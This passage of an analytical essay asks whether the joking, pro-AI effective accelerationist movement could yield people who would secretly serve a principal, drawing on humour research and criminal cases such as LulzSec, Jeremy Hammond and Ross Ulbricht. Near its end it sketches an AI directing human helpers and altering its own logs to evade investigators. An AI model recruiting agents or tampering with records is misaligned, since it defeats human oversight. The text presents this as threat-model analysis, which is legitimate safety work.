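Jokes also mark who belongs. Stoner (2023), in *Schrödinger's Joke*, describes alt-right memes as a stock of inside jokes, and the test about forks likewise amuses only people who know what a fork is. *Relational Humor and Identity Framing in the "Virgin vs. Chad" Meme Format* calls humour both "signal and shield", since it marks belonging and allows denial. People also need to agree on less to share a joke than to share a creed. An analysis described in the University of Exeter's *Toxic ideas online are spreading and growing through the use of irony* credits irony with helping to hold together mixed coalitions such as the Brexit campaign. This would suit effective accelerationists, who can all laugh at a decel while disagreeing about what acceleration is for. But the jokes mark insiders less well now that the US government makes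 its own pro-AI memes.

Finally, a joke can make an extreme idea familiar before anyone has to defend it. Jezos's "will of the universe" became a running joke about a "thermodynamic god", and someone can repeat that joke for months without asking whether humanity should make way for machines.

### Poe's law

In August 2005, during an argument about creationism on a Christian web forum, a user called Nathan Poe remarked that without a winking smiley, any parody of a creationist would be mistaken by someone for the real thing. People have since widened the remark into Poe's law, the principle that outsiders cannot reliably tell a parody of extreme views from a sincere statement of them unless the author signals their intent. Aikin (2009), in *Poe's Law, Group Polarization, and the Epistemology of Online Religious Discourse*, warned that repeatedly invoking the law in arguments may entrench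 the two sides further.

Mowshowitz believed that Jezos expected his programme to kill everyone and was content with that. In the comments under Mowshowitz's post, one reader quoted the founding notes at length to show that Jezos did care whether conscious minds survived. Another replied that Jezos "deliberately obscures any actual point he has" with irony and technical nonsense, and that the quoted passage could therefore be read in several ways. Surveys can't settle what members think either, because people who joke in their profiles may also joke in their answers. Mowshowitz mentions surveys in which perhaps 15 per cent of the people willing to use the label endorsed the position he attributed to Jezos.

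Insiders have the same difficulty with one another. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024) describes a case from April 2024 in a loose network that included many accelerationists. A pseudonymous user called Janus had been posting strange, mystical conversations with the AI model Claude, and Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, asked what Janus was doing. Onlookers called it entertainment, not quite science, a friendly approach to an alien creature, or a bid for attention. Shanahan, who had been holding similar conversations, suggested that it was the study of an exotic artefact, philosophy, performance art and "weird and interesting fun", all at once. Janus agreed with every item. A person can therefore sometimes be joking and sincere at the same time.

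This uncertainty helps a would-be secret agent because colleagues may laugh off a remark that would alarm them if a more solemn person made it. But it also hinders them, because a serious member cannot tell who else is serious and so may never find the kind of committed companions who kept the Mississippi volunteers active. Repeating a joke is weak evidence of commitment. Suppose that 5 per cent of members are committed, and that nine in ten of them repeat a certain joke, as do six in ten of the others. A member who repeats it then has about a 7 per cent chance of being committed, compared with 5 per cent for a member picked at random.

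### An open exit or a gradual slide

There is a plausible argument that joking keeps people harmless.

1. A member who states a belief as a joke can withdraw it at any time.
2. A belief that the member can withdraw so easily has cost them nothing.
3. Commitment forms when people pay costs for a cause.
4. So a member who only jokes does not become committed.

Calling a post a joke is not always as easy a way out as the argument assumes. An employer may not accept the excuse, and some people decline to use it. Verdon could have disowned Beff Jezos when *Forbes* named him, but by the end of that month he was speaking on podcasts and elsewhere as himself, according to Fortune (2023). This took little sacrifice, though, since he had a start-up to promote and the attention was useful. The argument's third step is also doubtful, since making a sacrifice may reveal commitment rather than create it.

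A bigger weakness is that the conclusion covers only members who do nothing but joke. Someone who jokes online can still acquire firm convictions from books, friends or work. The argument therefore gives a reason to think that joking does not create commitment, but the fourth premise fails only if joking prevents commitment. Joking does not always prevent people from taking serious risks, since members of Anonymous and the boogaloo movement, both known for their humour, have gone to prison.

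The opposing argument is that joking can lead people to act.

1. People will repeat as a joke an extreme idea that they would not defend in earnest.
2. With repetition the idea becomes familiar, and they resist it less.
3. Some of them come to believe it.
4. A few of the believers act on it.

Internet users call this slide "irony poisoning". The standard example is Dirk Denkhaus, a German who tried to set fire to a house sheltering refugees in 2015 after exchanging racist memes and Nazi greetings online. Jokes can also turn serious more innocently. While Verdon was still at Google, he started a business selling NFTs, a kind of digital collectible, as an April Fools' joke. He carried on when it made real money, and said it was "meta-ironic and then became post-ironic".

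Accelerationists have a theory of "hyperstition", which Nick Land defined as an idea that helps to make itself true by circulating. Confidence can lift a market in this way because many people act on the same expectation. It does not follow that repeating a joke will give any one person the resolve to break the law.

Both arguments can be right. Most people who joke may never become committed, but a few may slide into belief, and a principal would need only a few. How much the slide matters therefore depends on how often people reach its last two steps.

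### What researchers have found

The evidence is best for the beginning of the slide from joking to sincere commitment. *Exposure to Political Disparagement Humor and Its Impact on Trust in Politicians* cites research in which people challenged criticism of a political party less when it was made as a joke. Jokes may also carry extreme ideas further. Schmid, Schulze and Drexel, in *Unmasking the Dark Side of Humour*, coded 1,200 memes from German-language far-right channels on the messaging service Telegram in 2020 and 2021. Memes that combined explicit far-right ideas with humour got significantly more views than memes with only one of the two. Parody and aggressive humour on their own reduced a meme's reach. However, view counts only measure how far a meme travelled, and viewers may have been unmoved or disgusted.

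Experiments are better suited to showing whether humour changes minds, because researchers can decide who sees the joke, but their results so far conflict. *The underlying mechanisms of the persuasiveness of different types of satirical news* notes that funnier satire was associated with more favourable attitudes in some studies and less favourable ones in others. More generally, in *Exploring Radicalisation and Extremism Online*, Littler found no robust body of experiments supporting the common claim that viewing extreme content online leads to extreme views and actions.

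Some extremists say that they began by joking. In *Mountains of Evidence*, Marwick and Furl (2025) collected conversion stories from 14 Reddit forums, the social network Gab and 129 leaked far-right Discord chat servers. One participant had joined in with antisemitic remarks "as a meme", until "all of a sudden it stopped being a meme". Asked whether it had been only ironic at first, the participant answered, "Well sort of". They had already thought that Jews were strange and ran everything, though they did not yet deny the Holocaust. So even in this story, which seems to fit the argument well, the participant half believed the remarks from the start.

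Memes were not the usual explanation, either. The people in Marwick and Furl's collection mentioned books more often than friends, family or social media influencers. *From Memes to Infowars*, Evans's study of 75 fascist activists for the investigative group Bellingcat, lists ironic memes as one possible starting point alongside forums, far-right media and YouTube. *Why I Took the Blackpill* (Golbeck, Chen and Leitch, 2026) analysed incels' own accounts of their radicalisation. The main themes before radicalisation were appearance, social isolation, psychological problems and a search for someone to blame, and humour was not among them. People may not notice how jokes have affected them, which is a reason for more research, but that possibility is not evidence of an effect.

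Converts told all of these stories afterwards, often to an approving audience. Nobody collected the stories of people who made the same jokes and then lost interest. Marwick and Furl also had no records that followed individuals over time, and they say a writer's intentions are impossible to establish for certain. Their evidence shows that some people go from joking to believing, but not how many do or whether the joking caused the change.

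Loneliness could explain part of the connection. *A Lexicon for Studying Radicalization in Incel Communities* (2024) suggests that isolated people may say extreme things to keep their online friends and eventually come to believe them. If this hypothesis is correct, the friendships are the main cause of the change in belief, and solemn slogans might have the same effect as jokes.

The most useful comparison concerns the last step, from belief to action. *Online Signals of Extremist Mobilization* (Brown, Smith and colleagues, 2024) analysed 119,473 posts by 26 right-wing extremists later convicted of related offences and 48 who held similar views but had no such conviction. In a closer reading of ten people from each group, both groups debated ideology at almost exactly the same rate, in about 7 per cent of posts. Those later convicted mentioned weapons about 13 times as often and wrote more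 about security and offline activity. They also posted somewhat more hateful content, but across the full set of posts, hate speech and ideology were slightly associated with not having a conviction.

The best statistical models were only modestly better than guessing, with a balanced accuracy of about 64 per cent against 50. The study was exploratory, some of the unconvicted may have escaped notice, and nobody coded the posts for humour. It shows an association between practical talk and later action, but does not show whether joking leads to practical talk or to action. To find that out, researchers would have to follow people who joke, and similar people who do not, for years before anyone acts.

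### Two members, the same jokes

Imagine two engineers at AI companies, Lena and Tom, who post the same jokes about decels and the thermodynamic god. Lena finds the jokes funny, while Tom believes that slowing AI would be a crime against the future.

Joking leaves Lena an easy way out. If her employer complains or the jokes go stale, she will delete a few posts and lose nothing. Tom has the same way out but does not need it, since his conviction does not depend on the jokes. For him, the jokes mainly make a sincere belief look harmless.

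Lena might slide towards Tom's view, as the participant on Discord did. The research doesn't give the odds, but if the loneliness hypothesis is right, they would be lower for someone with a good job and friends outside the movement. She could also do something reckless without believing any of it. Jack Teixeira, a young American airman, shared classified documents with an online group of friends who liked guns, video games and memes, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison. No one was directing him, and he seems mostly to have wanted to impress his friends. Someone in a joking group can therefore cause a serious leak without believing in a cause, but years of secret work under direction would require someone more like Tom.

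Tom and Lena write identical posts, so an observer would have to look for something that Tom would do and Lena would not. The clearest sign would be a sacrifice that nobody could later pass off as a joke, such as giving up a much better-paid job because it conflicted with the cause. If 30 per cent of committed members and only 1 per cent of the rest would make such a sacrifice, a member who made it would have about a 61 per cent chance of being committed, compared with 7 per cent for one who repeated the joke. These figures are invented, but the comparison holds whenever a sacrifice deters the uncommitted much more than a joke does.

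A sacrifice would show that Tom was committed, but not that he intended to break the law. Brown and colleagues' results suggest that talk about how to do something forbidden would be a better warning of such an intention than talk about why it would be right, although nobody has tested this on people who leak secrets. Both signs would be least reliable for an agent who had already begun. The Cambridge spies stopped sounding like communists when they began working for Moscow, and Tom would have the same reason to delete his jokes if he became an agent.

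## Playful and technology-minded movements whose members went to prison

Lena and Tom are invented, but real people have gone from joking to committing serious crimes. Their records show better than any survey whether humour and commitment can go together. The cases most like effective accelerationism come from hacker groups, an armed American subculture, a chat group of young gamers, and the programmers who built tools for private messages and untraceable money. Most of these people broke the law repeatedly for months, but they acted on their own account rather than in sustained service to a principal.

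### Anonymous and LulzSec

Anonymous began among pranksters on the message board 4chan in the mid-2000s. Anyone could act in its name, and those who did often wore Guy Fawkes masks and used a pompous slogan that was partly a joke. In December 2010 its supporters disrupted the websites of PayPal, Visa and MasterCard, which had stopped processing donations to WikiLeaks, a publisher of leaked documents.

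Three years later thirteen people pleaded guilty to helping to disable PayPal's service briefly, according to the wire story *13 plead guilty to attacking Paypal servers* (2013). Prosecutors planned to drop the felony charge against most of them if they stayed out of trouble for a year. That would leave a misdemeanour, probation and, as The Daily Beast's *Inside the ‘PayPal 14’ Trial* reported, $5,600 each in restitution. Two defendants refused to admit a felony, although TechCentral.ie's *PayPal DDoS attackers plead guilty, some may walk free* reported that this could mean up to 90 days in jail. A defence lawyer, Stanley Cohen, called the deal a win for civil disobedience, because the defendants had done what they thought right and accepted the consequences. That description is generous, since the deal removed most of the consequences. For many of them the attack was nearly a one-off, and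 they may well have thought there were too many participants for anyone to prosecute.

LulzSec, an offshoot, was more openly frivolous. Its name combined a variant of "LOL" with "security", and IBTimes UK's *LulzSec hacking gang handed jail sentences* reports that it had more than 340,000 Twitter followers. Four hackers formed it in May 2011, after earlier break-ins had won them publicity, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Leading Member Of The International Cybercriminal Group “Lulzsec” Sentenced*. They stole data on about 100,000 users from Sony Pictures and about 200,000 from a video game company. The security firm F-Secure thought they did it for laughs and had "no sense of self-preservation". They also attacked the American broadcaster PBS in retaliation for a programme they thought unfair.

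In 2013 a British court jailed Ryan Ackroyd for 30 months, Jake Davis for 24 and an associate, Ryan Cleary, for 32. It gave Mustafa Al-Bassam, who was 18, a suspended sentence. All four had pleaded guilty. According to *UK court jails four Lulzsec hackers for cyberattacks* (2013), the prosecutor suggested that working from their bedrooms may have made them feel detached from the consequences, in which case they misjudged the risk. DW reported the judge's complaint that they had done all they could to hide their identities "while seeking publicity", a combination that is hard to sustain.

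Hector Monsegur, a founder of LulzSec and its best-known voice under the name "Sabu", was the quickest to cooperate. FBI agents confronted him in New York in June 2011, and he began working for them immediately. LulzSec lasted only about fifty days, and he was an informant for nearly three weeks of that time. He helped the FBI find and arrest eight of his colleagues. He served seven months, though Dark Reading's *No More Jail Time* (2014) put the sentence he might have faced at 259 to 317 months, or roughly 22 to 26 years.

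Monsegur had reasons to give in that were unrelated to the group's jokes. He was bringing up two young relatives, and some of the charges against him were for ordinary fraud, which no cause could excuse. He also knew most of his comrades only by their screen names. In McAdam's account of activism, a disapproving parent can outweigh a person's ties to other activists, and Monsegur's ties to the two children may well have outweighed his ties to his comrades in the same way.

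### Jeremy Hammond

Jeremy Hammond, a Chicago anarchist from the same circle, helped hack police associations, an FBI training site and companies that supplied the police and the military between June 2011 and February 2012. The best-known target was Stratfor, a private intelligence firm in Texas, in December 2011. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Jeremy Hammond Sentenced To 10 Years In Prison*, he and others took its employees' emails and the account details of about 860,000 subscribers or clients, and ran up more than $700,000 in unauthorised charges on stolen cards. Hammond told the court that the money had gone to humanitarian organisations. He pleaded guilty in 2013 and received ten years, the most his plea allowed.

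Jeremy Hammond had already served time on a two-year sentence for an earlier political hack. In a statement printed in *Hacktivist Jeremy Hammond’s Message to the World* (In These Times), he said he had understood "very clearly" that he was breaking the law and could go back to prison. He had tried petitions and peaceful protest and concluded that they did not work. The example of Chelsea Manning, the soldier who went to prison for giving military and diplomatic files to WikiLeaks, had made him ask whether he could in good conscience do less. He apologised for exposing the personal data of innocent people but still defended hacking as civil disobedience.

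Hammond's conduct six years later is better evidence than his statements in court, where defendants have reasons to sound principled. In August 2019 a federal court ordered him to testify before a grand jury, a panel that decides whether to bring charges, and gave him immunity, so prosecutors could not use his answers against him. He refused. The court held him in contempt from October until March 2020, when the grand jury had finished its work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Order* (2020). He had reaffirmed his refusal the day before the grand jury was dismissed.

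His supporters feared that the refusal could add more than two years to his imprisonment, because it interrupted a drug treatment programme that would have earned him an early release. ABC7 Chicago's *Suburban Chicago 'hacktivist' vows to stonewall grand jury after contempt order* also reported that they sold T-shirts with his picture. His silence therefore protected his standing with people he cared about, though few people would stay in prison for that alone. He left prison in November 2020, according to the Courage Foundation's *Jeremy Hammond*, a supporters' page.

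Hammond is the clearest evidence that a playful movement can contain someone who accepts prison for a cause. But he was already committed when he joined Anonymous, having protested against the Iraq war and served his first sentence. His case is therefore not evidence that Anonymous or its playfulness made him committed.

His case is also an unusually direct example of someone serving a principal he did not know about. By his own account, he had never heard of Stratfor until Monsegur, by then an informant, brought it to his attention. Monsegur then supplied lists of further targets, many of them foreign government websites, and an FBI-monitored server for the stolen files. Gizmodo's *Judge Orders Chelsea Manning and Jeremy Hammond Released From Jail* also says that an FBI informant instigated some of the crimes. Hammond said he had joined Anonymous because he believed in "autonomous, decentralized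 direct action". If his account is right, he then spent months acting on suggestions from an FBI informant.

Hammond refused several times to give Monsegur one of his tools, so he was not completely compliant. The FBI was also gathering evidence against him, which is not the usual aim of someone running a covert agent. But the arrangement worked for months because each suggestion was something Hammond already wanted to do. The earlier argument that a false cause runs out of plausible requests may therefore be too reassuring when the believer's own aims are broad.

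### The boogaloo movement

The boogaloo movement is a loose collection of armed Americans who expect, and in some cases want, a second civil war. Its name comes from *Breakin' 2: Electric Boogaloo*, a 1984 film about breakdancing whose title became a standard joke about sequels. Gun enthusiasts online used the joke to refer to a sequel to the Civil War. Soundalikes such as "big igloo" and "big luau" followed, so some members put igloos on their flags and wore Hawaiian shirts while carrying rifles.

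Steven Carrillo, an Air Force sergeant in California, later admitted that on 28 May 2020 he had asked on Facebook whether anyone was "down to boog" (Air Force Times, *Ex-Air Force staff sergeant who killed guard sentenced to 41 years*, 2022). The next night, while hundreds of people marched through Oakland against police brutality, he fired from a van at two guards outside a federal building, killing David Patrick Underwood and wounding the other man. Eight days later he ambushed and killed a sheriff's sergeant, Damon Gutzwiller. Before his arrest he wrote "boog" on a car in his own blood.

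Carrillo pleaded guilty to the federal charges after prosecutors agreed not to seek the death penalty, and received a 41-year sentence. A state court then gave him life without parole for killing Gutzwiller. Robert Justus, who drove the van, also received a life sentence, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Carrillo's lawyer told Courthouse News that Carrillo was remorseful, and cited the suicide of Carrillo's wife in 2018 and a "mental health crisis" just before the Oakland shooting. Grief and illness may therefore partly explain actions that look ideological.

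The jokes plainly did not stop Carrillo, and they may have helped him, because a request for an accomplice could pass as banter among people who said such things every day. But he also had associates offline. Prosecutors linked him to the Grizzly Scouts, a small militia that they said had formed that spring to attack the police.

It is hard to say whether he accepted his punishment or misjudged the risk. Someone who thinks a civil war is about to start may not expect the courts to keep working long enough to matter. An accelerationist who expected superhuman AI within three years might discount a ten-year sentence in the same way, because they would expect the world to be unrecognisable for most of it. This kind of thinking makes a reckless act easier, but it is less help with years of secrecy, because the expected event keeps not happening.

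### Jack Teixeira

Teixeira, the airman who leaked documents to impress his friends on Discord, had a top-secret clearance because he maintained classified computers at an air base in Massachusetts. From about January 2022 until his arrest in April 2023, he shared hundreds of pages of secrets, some about the war in Ukraine. He posted them to the chat group along with racist and sexist memes, according to GBH's *Pentagon secrets leaker Jack Teixeira sentenced to 15 years in prison* (2024).

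His superiors warned him twice about his interest in classified material, but he carried on, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Air National Guardsman Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison*. Shortly before his arrest, he destroyed his devices and urged his friends to delete their accounts. He later pleaded guilty and apologised in court for the harm he caused. He seems to have misjudged the risk, even after the warnings, rather than decided that a cause was worth fifteen years in prison.

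Teixeira's leaks lasted longer than Hammond's hacking with Anonymous, but they were hardly secret. Someone who wants status from a secret has to tell people about it, and Teixeira showed the documents to a chat room while hiding the leaks from his employer. Other users then passed the documents on.

An engineer at an AI company could similarly post details of an unreleased model to impress the members of an e/acc group chat without believing anything in Jezos's notes. The movement would then have provided an audience, which any group of admiring friends could do.

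### The closest match

The cypherpunks resemble effective accelerationists more than any of these groups do. They began in 1992 as a circle of programmers around San Francisco, with a mailing list and a punning name. They thought encryption could protect people from governments better than any law. Timothy May, a founder and retired Intel physicist, parodied Marx and Engels by opening a manifesto with the spectre of "crypto anarchy" haunting the modern world. Bitcoin grew out of the same ideas and added the prospect of getting rich. Effective accelerationists also combine technology, memes, profit and dislike of the state, and also believe that building something does more good than voting.

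Cypherpunks valued secrecy for its own sake and worked hard on tools for it, whereas *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* does not mention it. Of the playful, technical movements, the cypherpunks should have been the most likely to produce people who could keep a dangerous secret for years.

Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released the encryption program PGP for free in 1991. He rushed to finish it because a Senate bill would have pressed companies to give the government access to private messages, and he missed five mortgage payments while he worked. Copies soon reached other countries. American law then treated strong encryption as a munition, so customs officials investigated for three years whether he had exported arms without a licence. His supporters' response was partly a prank. MIT Press published the source code as a book, because officials would find it harder to stop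 a book from being exported. The government dropped the investigation in January 1996 without charging him.

Zimmermann never went to prison, but he had run a real risk of it and knew that by 1993. He had earlier been arrested at protests against nuclear weapons. He was probably as committed as Hammond, and he worked almost entirely in the open, publishing under his own name, giving interviews and testifying to Congress.

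Ross Ulbricht secretly ran Silk Road, an online market used mainly to buy and sell illegal drugs, from early 2011 until October 2013. He called himself Dread Pirate Roberts, after a character in the comic film *The Princess Bride*, and told the site's users that every trade outside the government's control weakened the state. Prosecutors said he earned about $13 million in commissions and tried to pay for several killings to protect the site. There is no evidence that anyone died, and he never stood trial for attempted murder.

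After his arrest, Ulbricht tried to avoid punishment rather than act as a martyr. His lawyer admitted that Ulbricht had created Silk Road but told the jury that he had soon handed it to others, who later left him to take the blame. The jury did not believe this account. Before sentencing, Ulbricht asked the judge to leave him his old age. She gave him life without parole in 2015, and he served more than eleven years in all before President Trump pardoned him in January 2025.

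This doesn't prove that he lacked conviction. A committed agent has no duty to plead guilty, and Philby fled to Moscow rather than stand trial. But for almost three years Ulbricht had both ideological and financial reasons to run the site, so nobody can say how long he would have run it for nothing. He also worked for himself. Working secretly for someone else, without money or even pseudonymous fame, would have tested his commitment much more.

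Roman Storm's case is less like covert service, because he and the other two founders of Tornado Cash worked largely in the open. Tornado Cash is a "mixer", a service that obscures who has paid whom in cryptocurrency, and the founders defended it as a protection for ordinary people's privacy. According to the IRS's *Founder of Tornado Cash crypto mixing service convicted* (2025), it also moved more than $1 billion in criminal proceeds, including money stolen by North Korean hackers, and the founders made over $12 million. Prosecutors at Storm's trial used a photograph of him in a T-shirt that showed the Tornado Cash logo on a washing machine, the kind of image that is harder to explain as only a joke in front of a jury.

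In August 2025 the jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison, but could not agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions evasion. Storm asked the judge that September to overturn the conviction, and in March 2026 prosecutors asked for a new trial on the two undecided charges. A Dutch court had already sentenced another founder, Alexey Pertsev, to five years and four months. Storm has always maintained that he wrote lawful software which other people misused. He is disputing what the law forbids, so he did not accept punishment for a cause, and if he is right, he committed no crime.

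### The cases against the five conditions

The table rates these people against the five conditions for serious commitment drawn earlier from research on activists, communes and spies. The ratings are judgements, and some rest on little more than a defendant's statements in court.

| Case | Non-negotiable value | Ties to committed people | Earlier costs | Urgent threat | Saw no lawful route | Offending |
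|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PayPal defendants | Partly | Loose | Few known | Yes | Partly | Mostly a single act |
| British LulzSec members | No | Online only | None known | No | No | Repeated, for months |
| Monsegur | No | Online only | None known | Partly | No | Repeated, for about six months |
| Hammond | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Repeated, for about eight months |
| Carrillo | Probably | Yes, but recent | Unclear | Yes | Probably | Two attacks in eight days |
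| Teixeira | No | No | No | No | No | Repeated, for about 15 months |
| Zimmermann | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | None proved; acted openly |
| Ulbricht | Yes | Few | Some | No | Yes | Continuous, for almost three years |
| Storm | Partly | Business partners | None known | No | No | Continuous, mostly in the open |

Hammond comes closest to meeting all five conditions, and he is the only one who chose more time in prison when he could have avoided it. Zimmermann meets the first four but not the fifth. He thought he could defend privacy by publishing a program and arguing for it, so he had no reason to hide. Hammond and Ulbricht had given up on lawful politics, and both worked in secret. The fifth condition had the weakest research support, but in these cases it seems to matter most to whether a committed person goes underground.

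Teixeira, like Ames, meets none of the conditions and did serious damage anyway.

Nine rows are weak evidence, particularly since the ratings came after the outcomes were known. Monsegur's "no" in the first column is the worst example. The main reason to think he treated no value as non-negotiable is that he gave in at once, so the rating cannot also explain why he gave in. A fair test would rate people before their arrest.

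### Whether jokers can keep a secret

The cases suggest that playful movements can produce risky acts but seldom disciplined, lasting secrecy. LulzSec's founders stayed free for weeks or months, and Carrillo for eight days after his first attack. Teixeira lasted fifteen months, but other people knew about his leaks before his employer did. Philby, by comparison, spied for twenty-nine years.

Ulbricht is the exception. He ran a large criminal business every day for almost three years while living in shared flats under false pretences. But even he was careless by the standards of the Cambridge spies. He told a friend and a girlfriend about the site, and he kept a diary of his crimes on the laptop that the FBI seized.

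However, the pattern may have little to do with humour. Most of these offenders were under thirty, and they left electronic traces that a spy in the 1930s did not. More importantly, none of them had a principal to train and steady them. Only Hammond had a principal at all, and that principal was building a case against him. Philby's Soviet officers, by contrast, told him whom to avoid and when to stay quiet. If these offenders had short careers mainly because they lacked such officers, the pattern is no reassurance about a case with a capable principal. An AI that could plan for its helpers and answer them at any hour might supply much of the discipline that these offenders lacked.

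One group that took its cause very seriously kept its secret for years, far longer than LulzSec did. In the late 1990s, radical environmentalists in the western United States, acting for the Earth Liberation Front and the Animal Liberation Front, began burning down businesses and government buildings that they blamed for harming nature or animals. They set their last major fires in 2001, and the main arrests came only in December 2005, after one member had agreed to record conversations with the others.

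But many of them talked once they were arrested. Of the ten people a court in Oregon sentenced in 2007, six had agreed to help the prosecution. The other four admitted their own part but refused to name anyone else, much as Hammond did. People who had never treated their cause as a joke also gave up their friends when they faced decades in prison, so Monsegur's quick cooperation is weak evidence that jokers are especially likely to talk. The comparison gives some support to the idea that solemn groups keep secrets for longer, but one such group can't settle the question, and its members also had the advantage of knowing one another in person.

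### The people nobody caught

Most of the people listed here were included because the authorities caught them, which is a serious flaw in all of this evidence. Someone who served a cause in secret and succeeded would not appear in the table.

Suppose a movement has produced 20 careless offenders and 20 disciplined ones, and the police catch half of the careless ones and one in twenty of the disciplined ones. On average, they will arrest ten careless offenders and one disciplined one, but there is about a 36 per cent chance (0.95²⁰) that they will catch none of the disciplined ones. A historian would then find only careless offenders and conclude that the movement could not keep a secret, even though half of its offenders were disciplined.

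Despite this problem, Hammond's case alone shows that a joking movement can contain someone who will go to prison for a cause, so the fourth premise is sound within its limits. Selection does undermine claims about frequency, including the "seldom" in the pattern above. Comparing groups helps a little, because the police may miss the best agents in every movement. The comparison with the environmental arsonists therefore has some value, but it would mislead if solemn agents were harder or easier to catch than joking ones.

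There is some evidence of people who were never caught or identified. After the attack on PayPal, the company gave the FBI about a thousand internet addresses linked to it, and prosecutors charged 14 people in the main case. Nobody has identified the person who leaked Meta's LLaMA model through 4chan, a message board known for its jokes. Bitcoin's inventor, who used the name Satoshi Nakamoto, published the design on a cryptography mailing list in 2008, worked with other programmers for about two years, and then withdrew without revealing who they were. Inventing Bitcoin was not a crime, and Nakamoto is not known to have worked for anyone, but staying anonymous required a kind of discipline that Ulbricht, who came from the same culture, lacked.

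Some people who are not in the table also act openly. *North Korea's Favorite Bitcoin Mixer Criticized for Not Blocking Stolen Funds* (Torpey, 2026) describes Kruw, the pseudonymous coordinator of a service for mixing bitcoin payments. In November 2026 Kruw was celebrating the service's growth on X when an investigator replied that its largest user was a North Korean hacking group. The US Secret Service had named the service in a public alert the year before and warned that knowingly processing illicit funds through a mixer is a crime. Kruw has argued that nobody can prove they have been robbed, and some well-known Bitcoin developers think any tool that protects privacy will also protect thieves. Kruw has not been convicted of anything. Kruw is publicly defiant, though under a false name, and posting about the service's market share is as unlike Philby's secrecy as LulzSec's posts were.

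Time reduces the problem only under some conditions. Melita Norwood, a British secretary, began passing documents to the Soviet Union in the 1930s and continued for about four decades. The public learned of it only in 1999, when she was 87, because a KGB archivist had defected with notes copied from the files. LulzSec dissolved in 2011 and effective accelerationism began in 2022, so if exposure takes as long as it did for Norwood, it is too early to expect much of it. Her exposure also depended on the KGB keeping records and the archivist betraying it. If an AI were directing the agents, the nearest equivalent would be the logs of what it had done, and investigators would learn from them only if the AI's developer had kept them and the AI had been unable to alter them.

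## Investors, careers and what members stand to lose

Unlike Melita Norwood, who had no prospect of getting rich from communism, many effective accelerationists expect AI to make them rich, and they can pursue that lawfully and openly. This is a reason to doubt the fifth premise, that secret action would offer members something open action does not. A member whose ordinary job serves the cause, pays well and impresses friends would need an unusual reason to risk it.

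### Endorsements and a manifesto

Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan gave up nothing by adding "e/acc" to their profiles. The New Atlantis describes such labels as a sign of solidarity, but this one may also have been good for business. Andreessen's firm and Tan's incubator compete with other investors for promising founders, and a founder who wants to build AI quickly may prefer an investor who isn't nervous about it. Because people can adopt the label without giving anything up, it can't be used to distinguish believers from those who only want the benefits.

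Andreessen's firm published his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" on its website on 16 October 2023. In about 5,200 words, he argues that a good society needs growth, that only technology can sustain that growth, and that free markets develop technology best. He expects intelligence and energy to reinforce each other until most things are cheap. He lists sustainability among the ideas he calls enemies.

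One passage in Andreessen's writing could justify a serious sacrifice. He writes that slowing AI will cause deaths, and that deaths AI would have prevented are "a form of murder". Someone who took this literally might think a theft or a leak was justified. But people often call something murder without acting on it. Most people who say this of abortion never break a law over it, although a few have gone to prison for attacking clinics. Andreessen, whose fortune was about $1.35 billion in 2022, urges his readers to build things. His own contributions have also been lawful. He has invested, published and helped to fund a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates.

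### The founder's company

Guillaume Verdon's fortunes depend on Extropic, a chip company he founded with Trevor McCourt in 2022. Its chips use the small random fluctuations in transistors, which ordinary chips suppress, to draw samples from a probability distribution that the programmer sets. A language model does roughly the same thing when it generates its next word. The company aims to do this work with far less electricity than ordinary chips use.

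Extropic raised $14.1 million in its first large funding round, according to SiliconANGLE's *Extropic raises $14.1M to build ‘physics-based computing’ hardware for generative AI* (2023). BetaKit's *Founded by Alphabet alums, Canadian-led AI hardware startup Extropic* lists the co-founders of the AI company Cohere among the backers, along with Tobias Lütke, a co-founder of Shopify who had praised Andreessen's manifesto. Andreessen's firm is not among the seven funds that SiliconANGLE names, though the round also had more than a dozen other backers. His praise for Beff Jezos may therefore have had nothing to do with a stake in Jezos's company.

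On 29 July 2026 the US Department of Commerce announced plans to give Extropic up to $75 million, more than five times what the company raised in 2023. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 7 Companies* explains that the department must still approve the final award and would receive a minority stake without control. Extropic (2026) describes the letter of intent as non-binding. The company has built and tested a prototype, the X0. The money would help it run the first clusters of a production-scale chip, the Z1, and make a successor at an American factory. In September, Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) presented AI models designed for the Z1, with a reported energy efficiency more than a hundred times that of the graphics chips that run most AI today.

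### Why self-interest should prevent sacrifice

An effective accelerationist can serve the cause by having a successful career. AI companies pay engineers well, often partly in shares, so someone who helps build a better model advances the movement's goals and gets richer from the same work. A criminal conviction would end that career, and an immigrant might also face deportation.

A rough calculation with invented figures shows how much a believer stands to lose. Suppose a senior engineer earns $400,000 a year, and a conviction would mean five years in prison followed by twenty years in work that pays $100,000. She would lose $2 million while in prison and $6 million afterwards. If the chance of being caught is one in four, her expected loss is $2 million, not counting the misery of prison. She would have to believe that her crime did more for AI than she could do by staying free, working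 for years and giving away $2 million.

Verdon also approves of self-interest. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in December 2023, he argued that it would help make AI safe. He said companies that deploy AI should be liable for the harm it does, so that they will refuse to buy unreliable systems and the market will favour reliable ones. When Fridman asked whether there was any case for caution, Verdon replied that the market would provide it, because everyone in it "is acting out of self-interest". A member who ruined herself for the cause would not fit this theory. Verdon also spoke of duty, in particular a responsibility to the additional people that a larger civilisation could support. Someone might accept prison for their sake, but Verdon presented this responsibility as a reason to build.

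The movement does admire one kind of sacrifice, that of the founder who gives up a safe salary for a risky start-up. According to The New Atlantis, effective accelerationists look down on people who settle for a middling job at a big technology company and chase promotions "instead of making history". This attitude makes covert service harder, because an engineer who follows it leaves the large company and loses access to its secrets. An agent would have to stay for years in a job that fellow members look down on.

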